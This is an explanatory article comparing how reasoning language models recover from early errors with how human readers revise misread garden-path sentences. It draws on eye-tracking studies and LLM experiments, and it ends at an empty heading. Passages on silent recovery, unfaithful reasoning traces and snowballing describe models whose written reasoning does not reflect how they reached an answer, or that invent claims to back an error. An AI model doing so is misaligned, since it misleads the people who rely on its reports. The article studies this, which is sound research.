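# How language models recover from early errors in their reasoning

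## Early commitments in sentences and in reasoning traces

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one), adding it to the text, and predicting again. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. If an early step is wrong, it stays in the text that the model uses to predict every later token. The model may then build on the error, point it out and correct it, or reach the right answer without correcting it in writing. Some research on these outcomes borrows from psycholinguistics, which has studied for decades how people give up a mistaken first interpretation of a sentence.

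### How a model writes

At each step the network takes the question and whatever it has already written, the prefix, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of these steps, where the bar means "given":

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the network gives "23" a probability of 97% and "28" a probability of 1%. The sampler will occasionally draw "28", and the prefix will then be the same as if the network had given "28" a probability of 100%.

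The network's internal states for past tokens are also fixed. Nearly all these models are transformers, the architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In each layer, a transformer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens and gives more weight to the values of those that match better. A mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. A token's internal states therefore depend only on that token and the ones before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, notes that software can store the keys and values of past tokens once and reuse them, since they never change.

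A model that has written "28" can only add text after it. It cannot change the number to "23" or recompute the states it built on reading "28". Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, conclude that in such models mistakes are permanent and propagate through the rest of the output. The wrong token is permanent, but the mistake does not always propagate, because the model can write "wait, that number is wrong" two lines later.

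There are exceptions, most of them experimental. Diffusion language models start from a masked or random sequence and refine many positions in parallel, and some versions can overwrite any token they have produced. Many of these models, however, work block by block (256 tokens at a time in Google's Gemma Diffusion) and condition each block on the finished ones, which limits their freedom to revise. *Reviser* (2026) describes models with a delete action, but in one test all but 15 of 68,526 deletions removed the token written immediately before, which doesn't help with a bad first line. *Free()* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a module that scans the trace at intervals and marks redundant passages, rather than wrong ones, for an outside program to cut. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) proposes a transformer that updates the keys of earlier tokens as later ones arrive, which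 changes part of the model's internal record of the text but not the text itself.

### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) obtained such traces by prompting alone. They put eight examples with the steps written out before each question, and the model imitated the format. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models they tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing and tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

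"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports two control experiments on the 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA that bear on early errors. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning steps, and in the other it wrote the steps after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than answering directly. The benefit of writing out steps seems to come from having meaningful text in the prefix when the model produces its answer. A wrong step is in the prefix too, so it could also affect the answer.

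Reasoning models write long traces without worked examples in the prompt because developers have trained them to, usually by reinforcement learning or on the traces of another reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such method. For the first version, R1-Zero, the training procedure sampled sixteen responses to each question and rewarded correct final answers, as well as responses that put the reasoning between two tags to separate it from the answer. It did not reward or penalise the reasoning steps themselves. During training, accuracy on a US mathematics competition (AIME 2024) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the traces grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became frequent in passages where the model went back over its earlier steps. Unlike prompted chains of thought, which imitated tidy solutions, these traces contain checking, backtracking and second attempts.

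DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train several smaller models, a process called distillation. Experiments on error recovery often use these models because their weights are public and anyone can edit their traces, which is not possible with most closed models.

### A sentence and a word problem

*While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods* is a garden-path sentence, one whose opening invites a reading that a later word rules out. Most readers first take "the deer" as the thing hunted, but "ran" needs a subject, and only the deer can fill that role. Readers then have to replace their first interpretation, which psycholinguists call reanalysis. In the corrected reading, the man was hunting (the sentence doesn't specify what) while the deer ran. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, used this sentence to question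 the assumption that readers either repair the first reading completely or fail to understand the sentence at all. After finishing the sentence, many people still agree that the man hunted the deer. Residue is the influence that an abandoned interpretation keeps on later processing.

Now take a word problem from Wei and colleagues. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? The answer is 9. Suppose a model opens its trace with "The cafeteria starts with 28 apples." That is an early commitment, meaning an assumption, interpretation or answer adopted near the start that restricts what follows. Carried forward correctly, it gives 14. The trace could continue in at least these ways:

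| Continuation after "The cafeteria starts with 28 apples." | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 28 − 20 = 8, and 8 + 6 = 14. | 14 | Error carried to the answer |
| 28 − 20 = 8. Wait, the question gives 23 apples, not 28. 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. | 9 | Acknowledged recovery |
| 28 − 20 = 8, and 8 + 6 = 14. | 9 | Silent recovery |

In the first row, the answer is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. A model can also do worse than carry an error forward, by making further false claims to support it. This is called snowballing, and it would occur here if the model explained the 28 by inventing a delivery of five apples that morning.

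Recovery means reaching the correct final answer after an error that would have made it wrong if carried forward. This condition excludes the many slips in a trace that don't affect the result. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) checked by hand that each error they studied would have changed the answer. Because the definition considers only the outcome, it also counts lucky recoveries. When Wei and colleagues read 50 LaMDA traces that ended in correct answers, they found two in which faulty reasoning had led to the correct answer by coincidence.

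Detection is recognising that a step is wrong, whether or not a repair follows. In the second row, the model shows detection by writing "Wait, the question gives 23 apples". If it then continued with 28, or replaced 28 with another wrong number, it would have detected the error without recovering. In an acknowledged recovery, the model both states in the trace that there was an error and repairs it.

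Models do produce traces like the one in the third row. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, show one from a 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. They inserted the false sum 3 + 4 = 6 into its reasoning. The model carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, ended its reasoning, and then gave the correct answer, $18, without correcting the error. A silent recovery can also happen inside the trace, again leaving the error uncorrected. For example, the model might write "23 − 20 = 3" directly beneath the line about 28 apples and never mention the mismatch.

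In such a case, we can't tell from the text alone whether the model detected the error. It may have detected the error without writing so, or it may have worked out the answer from the question without using the trace. Researchers therefore also look at internal activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from them, such as whether the current step is correct. Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal states with states from another input to find out which ones cause an effect.

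Silent recovery also raises the question of whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Yee and colleagues use a narrower test, under which reasoning text is faithful if it offers a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. They therefore call acknowledged recovery "faithful" and silent recovery "unfaithful". A trace might pass their test but not reflect the computation, if it gives a valid argument for an answer that the model reached in another way.

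A reward based on final answers does not distinguish the second row from the third. Under the R1-Zero scheme, both would receive the full reward if the tags were in place.

Real traces are harder to sort into the three rows than the table suggests. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use nearly the same three categories, which they call error propagation, self-correction and silent bypass. They had another language model label continuations written by Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter Google model. How it divided recoveries between the last two categories depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Across four wordings, the share of the same 15,336 texts labelled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators working from written definitions agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500, so the distinction appears to be real. Still, a published rate of silent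 recovery deserves little trust unless the reader knows who or what did the labelling. Traces that end in a wrong answer are much easier to classify.

### How far the comparison goes

Readers and models both take in words in order and commit before they have all the evidence. The parallel is closest when the model is reading a garden-path sentence. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026), a study of 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, points out that when "ran" arrives, the model has already computed its states for "the deer" with the deer as the object, and those states stay in the context unchanged. The states it computes from "ran" onward can encode the corrected reading. The architecture alone does not determine which set of states the model will use when it processes later text.

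Readers slow down when they revise an early interpretation, and a model that catches its misreading has to use extra tokens to restate the quantity and redo every step that depended on it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 wrote somewhat longer traces for prompts built on garden-path sentences than for simpler counterparts. This is consistent with reanalysis taking extra work, though length alone doesn't show what the additional text was for.

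The apple error differs from the misreading of the deer sentence in three ways. First, taking the deer as the object was reasonable given the words available at that point, whereas nothing in the problem ever supported 28. Second, "ran" comes after the misreading and forces the reader to reanalyze the sentence, but the cafeteria's 23 came before the error, and no later word has to conflict with 28. A model could finish the sum without meeting any contradiction, although the right number is still there to look up. Yee and colleagues call this a copying error and distinguish it from a miscalculation, where the correct value appears nowhere in the text. Third, reanalysis changes the structure of the deer sentence but keeps every word, while a model can correct "28 apples" only by contradicting its own sentence.

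The reader of the deer sentence revises an interpretation of someone else's words, while a model in mid-trace must revise words it wrote itself. This difference may matter a lot. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open-source non-reasoning models on identical errors, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own response. The models often corrected an error in the user's message but missed the same error in their own response. Tsui does not claim that authorship explains this result, because the two conditions differ in conversational role, which varies together with position in the dialogue. The models had not written the error in either condition, since Tsui inserted it in both.

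### Planted and natural errors

A planted error is one that experimenters insert into a reasoning trace, and a natural error is one that the model makes itself. Most of the evidence comes from planted errors, for practical reasons. Phan and colleagues found that models seldom make a mistake and then correct it in ordinary generation, and labelling every step of every trace to find such cases would have cost too much. Experimenters also know where a planted error is and what the correct value was.

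But planting errors also changes what researchers are studying. Jia and Mu, like Yee and colleagues, insert errors only into problems that the model has already solved, so the model is known to be capable of reaching the right answer. Natural errors are more common where the model is weak, and a model that fails to correct one may lack the knowledge to do so. Tsui prefers planted errors because they distinguish a failure to use knowledge from a lack of it.

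A planted error can also look out of place. A natural error is one the model produces itself, while a planted one may be very improbable given the text before it, which is a clue that it is wrong. Jia and Mu concede that no model would spontaneously produce some of their insertions, such as a flat assertion that the answer is "clearly" the wrong option. They defend the method on the grounds that models in use increasingly receive wrong steps from search results, software tools or other models. That is a good reason to study planted errors for their own sake, but not to treat them as a substitute for natural ones.

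When Phan and colleagues planted errors in grade-school problems given to distilled R1 models, silent recovery was the most common outcome. In unedited runs, however, fewer than 2% of responses combined a wrong conclusion in the trace with a right answer. Part of that gap exists because most unedited traces reached the right conclusion and had nothing to recover from. But the great majority of unedited traces that ended on a wrong value led to a wrong answer.

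*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training models to correct artificial errors did not teach them to correct their own, even when the artificial errors covered the mistakes the models could plausibly make.

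## How people revise a misread sentence

Researchers who study human readers can use garden-path sentences instead of inserting errors. Such a sentence leads most people into the same misreading, and the experimenter chooses in advance the word that will contradict it.

### Disruption at the conflicting word

Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, tracked the eyes of 16 students who read sentences such as these:

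- *Since Jay always jogs a mile this seems like a short distance to him.*
- *Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a very short distance to him.*

Readers tend to attach new words to the clause they are already reading, so they take "a mile" as the object of "jogs". That works in the first sentence, but in the second, "a mile" has to be the subject of "seems". Frazier and Rayner left out all commas, and in some versions they lengthened the phrase to "a mile and a half".

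With the longer phrase, the students spent 102 milliseconds per letter on the next two words in the misleading version, compared with 63 in the other version. The slowdown began with their first fixation (a pause of the eye) on those words, which averaged 301 milliseconds, up from 236 for the fixation just before it. With the shorter phrase, the increase was smaller and not statistically reliable.

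Frazier and Rayner concluded that readers commit to a single reading. If readers worked out both readings at once, they should have slowed down on the ambiguous phrase, but on their first pass the students read it about as fast per letter as the opening of the sentence, or faster. If readers put off the decision, they should have slowed down just after the phrase in both versions, but the slowdown there occurred mostly in the misleading one. Frazier and Rayner conceded that they had tested only the simplest rival theories. A theory in which readers work out both readings at once can predict the same difference between the versions if one reading takes longer to reject than the other.

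### Ranked readings and surprisal

In many later theories, readers can hold several analyses at once. Traxler (2014) describes accounts in which analyses become more or less prominent depending on the context and on what a reader has learned about particular words. For example, "hunted" often takes an object, so the object reading is more prominent at first. When the reader reaches "ran", the other reading becomes more prominent.

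Surprisal is a way to put a number on how unexpected a word is:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Halving a word's probability adds one bit. According to surprisal theory, the difficulty of a word is proportional to this number. Suppose that after *While the man hunted the deer* a reader gives the object reading 95% and the correct reading 5%. "Ran" is impossible under the object reading, and let it have a 20% chance under the correct one. Then:

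P(ran) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which is about 6.6 bits

A comma after "hunted" rules out the object reading, so P(ran) is 0.20 and the surprisal is 2.3 bits. Leaving out the comma adds 4.3 bits. This calculation includes no step for repairing the misreading, and the reader slows down only because "ran" was unlikely.

Timkey et al. (2026) compared next-word probabilities from language models with eye movements from hundreds of readers. The probabilities explained the early stages of reading, but not the backward eye movements and rereading that occur when a word is hard to fit into its context. Paape, Linzen and Vasishth (2026), in *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms*, modelled garden-path reading across four experimental methods and also concluded that surprisal from language models is not enough to explain it. Theories with a separate,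 effortful reanalysis step were meant to explain what surprisal does not. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) notes that these theories offer an explanation of both when the difficulty appears and why some garden paths are harder than others.

None of this shows how many readings people start with, because a person who tracks several but drops the unlikely ones will sometimes keep only the wrong one. They then have to rebuild the right one, much as Frazier and Rayner supposed.

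### Going back to the source of the error

A reader who notices a misreading could start the sentence again, retrace it backwards, or go straight to the place where the misreading began. Frazier and Rayner favoured the third option, which they called selective reanalysis. In their study, about half of all regressions (backward eye movements) landed in the ambiguous phrase, and the students they tested showed no sign of retracing the sentence step by step.

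The evidence for this is less decisive than it sounds. In sentences like the ones about Jay, 62% of regressions in the misleading versions ended in the ambiguous phrase, but so did 50% in the versions where nothing needed repair. The misleading versions did produce more regressions overall. Some students looked at the conflicting words for longer and never went back. Others, three in particular, often struggled on to the end and then reread from the beginning.

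Later results have been mixed. Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026), in *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors in reanalysis of "noisy-channel garden-path" sentences*, cite a 2024 experiment in which rereading did not improve comprehension of garden-path sentences, and a large 2025 eye-tracking study that did find targeted regressions. Their own experiment used a different sort of sentence:

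*The boy licked the big round ball into the net.*

No regrouping of these words gives a sensible meaning, but changing one letter of "licked" does. Noisy-channel theories treat a text as a possibly corrupted copy of what the writer meant. The reader weighs how likely each intended sentence is, and how likely it is that an error would have turned it into the words on the page:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

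"Kicked" does well on both counts. The reader has to decide that a word they already accepted is an error, which the deer sentence doesn't require. That is closer to correcting the figure of 28 apples in a reasoning trace.

Clark and colleagues also used *The boy licked the big round lollipop with delight*, which is identical to the first sentence up to "round". Any measure computed word by word, such as surprisal, gives "licked" the same value in both sentences. If readers return to "licked" more often in the first sentence, they must be using the later words to decide where to look. The 200 participants read blurred text online and moved the mouse to sharpen a small area, so the regressions are mouse movements used as a proxy for eye movements.

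People went back from "ball into the net" more often when it clashed with the verb, and they returned to the verb more often too. Compared with plausible sentences, the estimated increase in returns to the verb was 0.37 on the log-odds scale when changing one letter of the verb would repair the sentence, and 0.28 when the verb was an unrelated word ("read the big round ball into the net"). There was no detectable increase when no change to the verb could repair the sentence, as in "kicked the big round breath after the run". It is therefore fairly clear that readers return to a word whose replacement would help. It is less clear that similar spelling makes them more likely to do so, because the uncertainty ranges for 0.37 and 0.28 overlap. Participants had to say after each sentence whether they had noticed an error, which may have made them search harder than they normally would.

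Readers did not spend longer on the clashing words. Clark and colleagues suggest that people readily go back when they can, and that the same difficulty slows them down in experiments that prevent rereading. They also argue that rereading is efficient, because keeping every alternative to every word in mind would take a lot of memory and most words are not errors.

### What readers believe afterwards

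Christianson and colleagues studied what people believed after reading a sentence. In their first two experiments, 72 students read sentences about a man named Bill and answered "Did Bill hunt the deer?" Half saw one word at a time, and half saw the whole sentence and read at their own pace. Some versions replaced "the deer" with "the deer that was brown and graceful". The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers, which the researchers counted as wrong.

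| Sentence | One word at a time, short phrase | One word at a time, long phrase | Own pace, short phrase | Own pace, long phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 44.0 | 51.2 | 28.6 | 43.7 |
| While Bill hunted the deer paced in the zoo. | 20.2 | 43.7 | 11.1 | 31.4 |
| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods. | 21.4 | 31.0 | 10.7 | 16.3 |

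The third sentence is a control because it already names the pheasant as the thing hunted. People's confidence in their answers averaged 3.4 on a four-point scale. After garden-path sentences, they were nearly as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Plausibility made a large difference. The mention of the zoo gave readers a further reason to stop taking the deer as the object of "hunted", though it came too late to prevent that misreading. When the phrase was short, readers seem to have dropped the misreading completely, because the zoo sentence drew about as many "yes" answers as the control. But the control didn't mention a zoo, and one that did might have drawn even fewer "yes" answers.

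The longer phrase made revision harder because readers had committed to the wrong reading for longer, not because it had more words. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) found that a sentence is easy to reanalyse when adjectives come before the noun ("the brown and furry deer") and hard when a clause follows it ("the deer that was brown and furry"). In the second case, the reader meets "deer" early and reads several more words, still treating it as the thing hunted, before reaching "ran".

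Christianson and colleagues then checked whether people had revised their first reading at all. After *As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor*, 85% of answers to one question correctly said that the steak fell, yet 73% of answers to another said that Harry chewed it. The two figures add up to 158%, so unless the questions themselves changed people's minds, readers held both beliefs at least 58% of the time. In those cases, they had made the steak the subject of "fell" but still treated it as the object of "chewed".

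### The inference objection

Saying that the man hunted the deer may not be a mistake, because the sentence mentions a deer and doesn't say what he hunted. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) gave people and language models the same questions in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*. They point out that the accurate answer to whether the man hunted the deer is "not necessarily".

This objection explains many of the wrong answers. When Christianson and colleagues reversed the clauses (*The steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor as Harry chewed*), readers had no misreading to revise, yet 51% still said that Harry chewed the steak. The garden-path order added 22.5 percentage points. It added only about 3 points with "the brown and juicy steak", where readers hold the misreading only briefly.

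Their last two experiments, with 16 students each, used verbs that block the inference. Without an object, "Anna dressed" means that she dressed herself. After sentences such as *While Anna dressed the baby that was small and cute spit up on the bed*, 66% of answers in the first of these experiments gave the misreading, such as that Anna dressed the baby, compared with 12.5% when the clauses were reversed. In the second, the figures were 57% without a comma after the verb and 11.5% with one. The samples are small, but the differences are very large, and guessing about what Anna probably did cannot explain them.

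Another worry was that the question itself suggests the misreading. In *Lingering Misinterpretations in Garden-Path Sentences*, Patson, Darowski and colleagues (2009) had 50 students read 24 of the same sentences and type a paraphrase of each from memory instead of answering a question. When the sentence had no comma, 72% of paraphrases kept both readings, as in "Anna bathed the baby and it spit up on the bed", and only 21% were fully correct. With a comma, 29% kept both readings and 62% were correct. Hardly anyone left out the main clause.

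The 29% rate calls for caution, because the comma should have prevented the misreading. The rate was 38% for verbs like "hunt" and 19% for verbs like "bathe", which suggests that readers' inferences contributed to it where the verb allowed them. Some readers may also have missed the comma or misremembered the sentence. Without the comma, the two kinds of verb had similar rates.

A noisy-channel account raises the objection again in a different form. If a reader suspects that a word is missing, they could sensibly repair the sentence to *While Anna dressed the baby it spit up on the bed*, which makes "yes" the right answer. In *Task-Dependent Noisy-Channel Processing in Syntactically Ambiguous Sentences*, Qian similarly interprets answers about the hunted deer as a compromise between the words on the page and expectations about plausible events. Using a reflexive verb to block the inference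 does not rule out this explanation.

### Why the first reading lingers

Christianson and colleagues explain their results by "good-enough" processing. To read the sentence correctly, a reader must make the deer the subject of "ran" and stop treating it as the object of "hunted". Only the first step is unavoidable, so a reader who thinks the sentence makes sense may skip the second. Christianson and colleagues compare this to a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people answer "two" and overlook that it was Noah.

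Readers might revise a misread sentence incompletely because they never build the correct structure, or because they build it without fully erasing the old one. In *Lingering Misinterpretations of Garden Path Sentences Arise from Competing Syntactic Representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) concluded that the second explanation is correct. In one eye-tracking experiment, readers noticed when a reflexive pronoun's gender didn't match the subject of the main clause, which they could do only if they had identified that subject. In another, the discarded meaning of one sentence interfered with reading the next. Fujita (2021), in *On the parsing of garden-path sentences*, also found that readers build the correct structure during revision but still keep the misreading.

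In 2001 Christianson and colleagues considered and rejected a version of this idea. They argued that if two complete readings compete, the newer one should win, and people undecided between them should be less confident. Christianson and Ferreira both co-wrote the 2013 paper, so they may have found the eye-tracking evidence stronger than those objections. But that evidence does not explain the high confidence. It is also unclear exactly what remains of the first reading. Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *Lingering misinterpretation of garden-path sentences and structural representation*, ask whether the syntax is still wrong or a meaning derived from it has stayed in memory.

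### Effects on later sentences

A misreading can also affect how people complete a later, unrelated sentence. Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006), in *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, had people read a garden-path sentence and then complete a fragment such as "While the nurse ...". By Ding's account of the first of three experiments, 33.6% of completions were transitive (the nurse washed something or someone) after the garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1% after a version of it with a comma. The difference is only 4.5 points, but people were not asked a question that could have reminded them of the misreading.

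Patson and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaschak and Glenberg (2004), who taught people a regional construction, "This meal needs cooked". The learners later read "This meal needs cooked vegetables" faster than people who had practised the standard "needs to be cooked". Presumably the learners had first read "cooked" during training as describing a food not yet named, and this failed attempt made that structure easier to process later. Van Gompel and colleagues accept that their own result fits either a memory trace of the abandoned reading or an incomplete reanalysis.

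### Disruption, interpretation and later influence

Separate measures of misreading include how much readers slow down at the conflicting word, whether they still hold a wrong belief at the end, and whether the misreading affects later sentences. The closest equivalents in a language model are surprisal at the conflicting word, answers to questions about the sentence, and changes in the text the model produces next.

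Frazier and Rayner's students answered nearly every comprehension question correctly, but the questions were about arbitrary details. Christianson and colleagues point out that a reader can confirm that the steak was juicy without revising their first reading of the sentence. Sentences can also become easier to read without being better understood. Ding cites a 2020 study by Fujita and Cunnings in which unambiguous example sentences made later garden-path sentences easier to read, but readers still misinterpreted them.

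A misreading's influence on later sentences is weak evidence of what the reader concluded. Patson and colleagues note that the sentence-completion experiments did not record how people finally understood the garden-path sentence. Someone might correctly deny that the man hunted the deer and still be slightly more likely to complete a later sentence so that the nurse washes the baby.

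## Garden-path experiments on language models

A language model has no reading time, so researchers estimate disruption from the surprisal of the word that rules out the initial interpretation. To compare this with a human slowdown, they need to convert bits of surprisal into milliseconds. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) estimated the conversion rate from ordinary sentences, by measuring how much longer people spend on a word for each extra bit, and then applied it to garden-path sentences. If surprisal theory is right, the same rate should hold for both kinds of sentence.

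### Too little surprise

The rate from ordinary sentences turned out to be far too low. Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues (2024) collected reading times from 2,000 people for several kinds of garden-path sentence, including this one, shown with its control:

- *The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef.*
- *The girl who was fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef.*

In the first sentence, most readers think the girl is feeding the lamb until they reach "was". In sentences like this, people spent over 300 milliseconds longer on the conflicting word and the two after it than in the control. The same words had about 4 bits more surprisal in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Each extra bit added about 2 milliseconds to reading time in ordinary sentences, so the predicted slowdown was only about 8 milliseconds.

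The shortfall might arise because models consider more interpretations of a sentence at once than people do. A person who has dropped the correct interpretation cannot make sense of "was". If a model still gives that interpretation some probability, "was" will be less surprising. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tested this idea with 20 recurrent neural network grammars. These models predict a sentence's structure along with its words, so the researchers could limit how many candidate structures a model kept at each word, from 1 to 1,000.

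Keeping fewer structures increased the predicted slowdown, and increased it most with roughly two to ten. With only one, the structures were so poor that the control sentences became difficult too. But the predicted slowdown was much smaller than the human one at every setting, and it was still too small when Timkey and colleagues used only structures that fit the wrong reading. In the earlier worked example, "ran" had a probability of zero under the object reading, but the trained models gave the conflicting word a fair amount of probability even under a reading that made it ungrammatical. Timkey and colleagues conclude that a full explanation of the human slowdown needs a further mechanism, such as reanalysis.

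That conclusion may be too strong. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 further on human reading times for garden-path sentences. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 accounted for 7% to 19% of the human slowdown on the word after the conflict, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards, it accounted for 73% to 83% when tested on new sentences with new ambiguous verbs. Its predictions of reading times for ordinary text also improved.

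When Yoshida and colleagues tried the method on relative clauses, whose difficulty most researchers attribute to memory rather than prediction, the best model captured only 22% of the human effect. They still worry that surprisal theory becomes impossible to refute if researchers may train a model in any way they like. Their result shows that a model's surprisal in garden-path sentences can be large enough to match human reading times, but ordinary training doesn't produce this. GPT-2's surprisal rises by 4 bits at the conflict, a sixteenfold drop in probability, but human reading times would suggest a much larger rise.

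All these models read from left to right. In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) compared such models, called causal, with masked models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. In sentences like the one about the deer, the conflicting word's surprisal was higher than in a control sentence, by an average of 6.18 in causal models and 2.51 in masked ones. A masked model can already use "into the woods" when it scores "ran", so we would expect a smaller effect. The evidence is thin because only two causal models, both versions of GPT-2, passed the technical checks. Baitalik and Datta also warn that the two kinds of score are not on the same scale.

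### Both readings at once

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find out which readings a model is keeping, since surprisal does not reveal this. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this noun is an object".

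Hanna and Mueller mainly studied Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. In a fragment such as *After the politician signed the bill*, "the bill" could be the object of "signed" or the subject of a clause still to come. The model's features for both readings were active at once. When they forced the subject features on and the object features off, the model's preference between the two kinds of continuation reversed. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no such effect. The features they identified clearly influence the model's predictions but do not explain all of its behaviour.

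So even a very small model can keep the correct reading available before the conflicting word appears. Hanna and Mueller then tested whether a model uses these features to answer questions about the finished sentence. Pythia could not answer yes-or-no questions reliably, so they used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, which answered 70.9% of the questions correctly for sentences like the deer one.

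Hanna and Mueller found little sign that Gemma either repaired its first reading or reanalysed the sentence. After a repair, the features that had encoded subjects and objects should also have affected its answers, while a reanalysis should have produced new features for the sentence's structure. But at most 0.2% of the important features were shared between predicting the next word and answering the question. The features with the most influence on the answers had little to do with grammar, and many just favoured "yes" or "no". Better tools might detect a reanalysis that the study missed, but for now, a correct answer from a model is poor evidence that it corrected its reading of the sentence.

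### Answers to comprehension questions

Amouyal and colleagues asked people and models an easy question about each sentence ("Did the deer run into the woods?") and a critical one ("Did the man hunt the deer?"). People saw each sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer. They got 95.4% of the easy questions right but 37.0% of the critical ones. The best model, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, scored 78%, and Google's Gemma-2-27B scored 74%. These averages include some sentences with the clauses reversed (*The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted*), which contain no garden path.

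Surprisingly, the models did not do better even though they had the whole sentence available when they answered. Prompting them to reason step by step before answering made no significant difference.

The scoring is part of the explanation. Amouyal and colleagues did not offer "not necessarily" as an option, and they counted "no" as correct because the sentence does not entail that the man hunted the deer. A model that answers "yes" may have misread the sentence, or may have read it correctly and made a sensible guess.

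The follow-up study, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), lets us separate the two. It tested 31 models on four types of garden path and three other difficult structures, each with a simpler control. The table shows an example of each garden-path type and the percentage of questions GPT-5 answered correctly at low reasoning effort.

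| Garden-path sentence | Question | Garden path | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | 32 | 27 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | 45 | 53 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | 45 | 80 |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | 65 | 98 |

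For sentences like the first one, removing the garden path did not help GPT-5 and raised people's accuracy only from 13.3% to 19.1%. Most of the "yes" answers to this question must therefore come from guessing what the man hunted. In the last two rows, the control rules out the wrong answer much more firmly, and GPT-5 scored over 30 points higher on it than on the garden-path version. GPT-5 did misread garden-path sentences, but the most famous type is poorly suited to showing this.

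GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the other three structures, such as sentences with one clause nested inside another. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested clauses mainly require memory, which models have plenty of, while garden-path sentences require the reader to discard an interpretation. That may be right, but the low control scores in the first two rows account for part of the gap.

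Amouyal and colleagues got cleaner evidence from an earlier paraphrasing test, in which they asked models to split each sentence into two. The correct response for the deer sentence was "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all the models scored above 90% when the clauses were reversed, and every model did worse on the garden-path versions. A guess about what the man was hunting should have affected both orders equally, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

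### The effect of longer reasoning

In the follow-up study, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high added 55 points to its score on sentences like the deer one. Very little of this gain can have come from correcting a misreading, because at low effort GPT-5 scored only 27% even on control sentences, which have no garden path. The extra reasoning more likely made it stricter about what the sentence entails. The gains of 36 points on sentences like "The complex houses married soldiers" and 29 points on sentences like the chef one are better evidence of reanalysis. They brought GPT-5 close to its low-effort scores on the controls.

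Smaller models often got worse with reasoning turned on. On deer-type sentences, accuracy fell 30 points for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model and 27 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The exact figures are uncertain because the reasoning scores came from a single prompt, compared with eight for the others. But all three distilled R1 models in the study lost accuracy on these sentences. Many experiments on planted errors use models of this kind.

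The slightly longer traces that R1 writes for garden-path sentences are less informative. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that traces also tended to be longer for sentences people found harder, but cautions against concluding that R1 processes them as people do. Some of the extra text could be about whether "not necessarily" means "no".

### Influence on the next sentence

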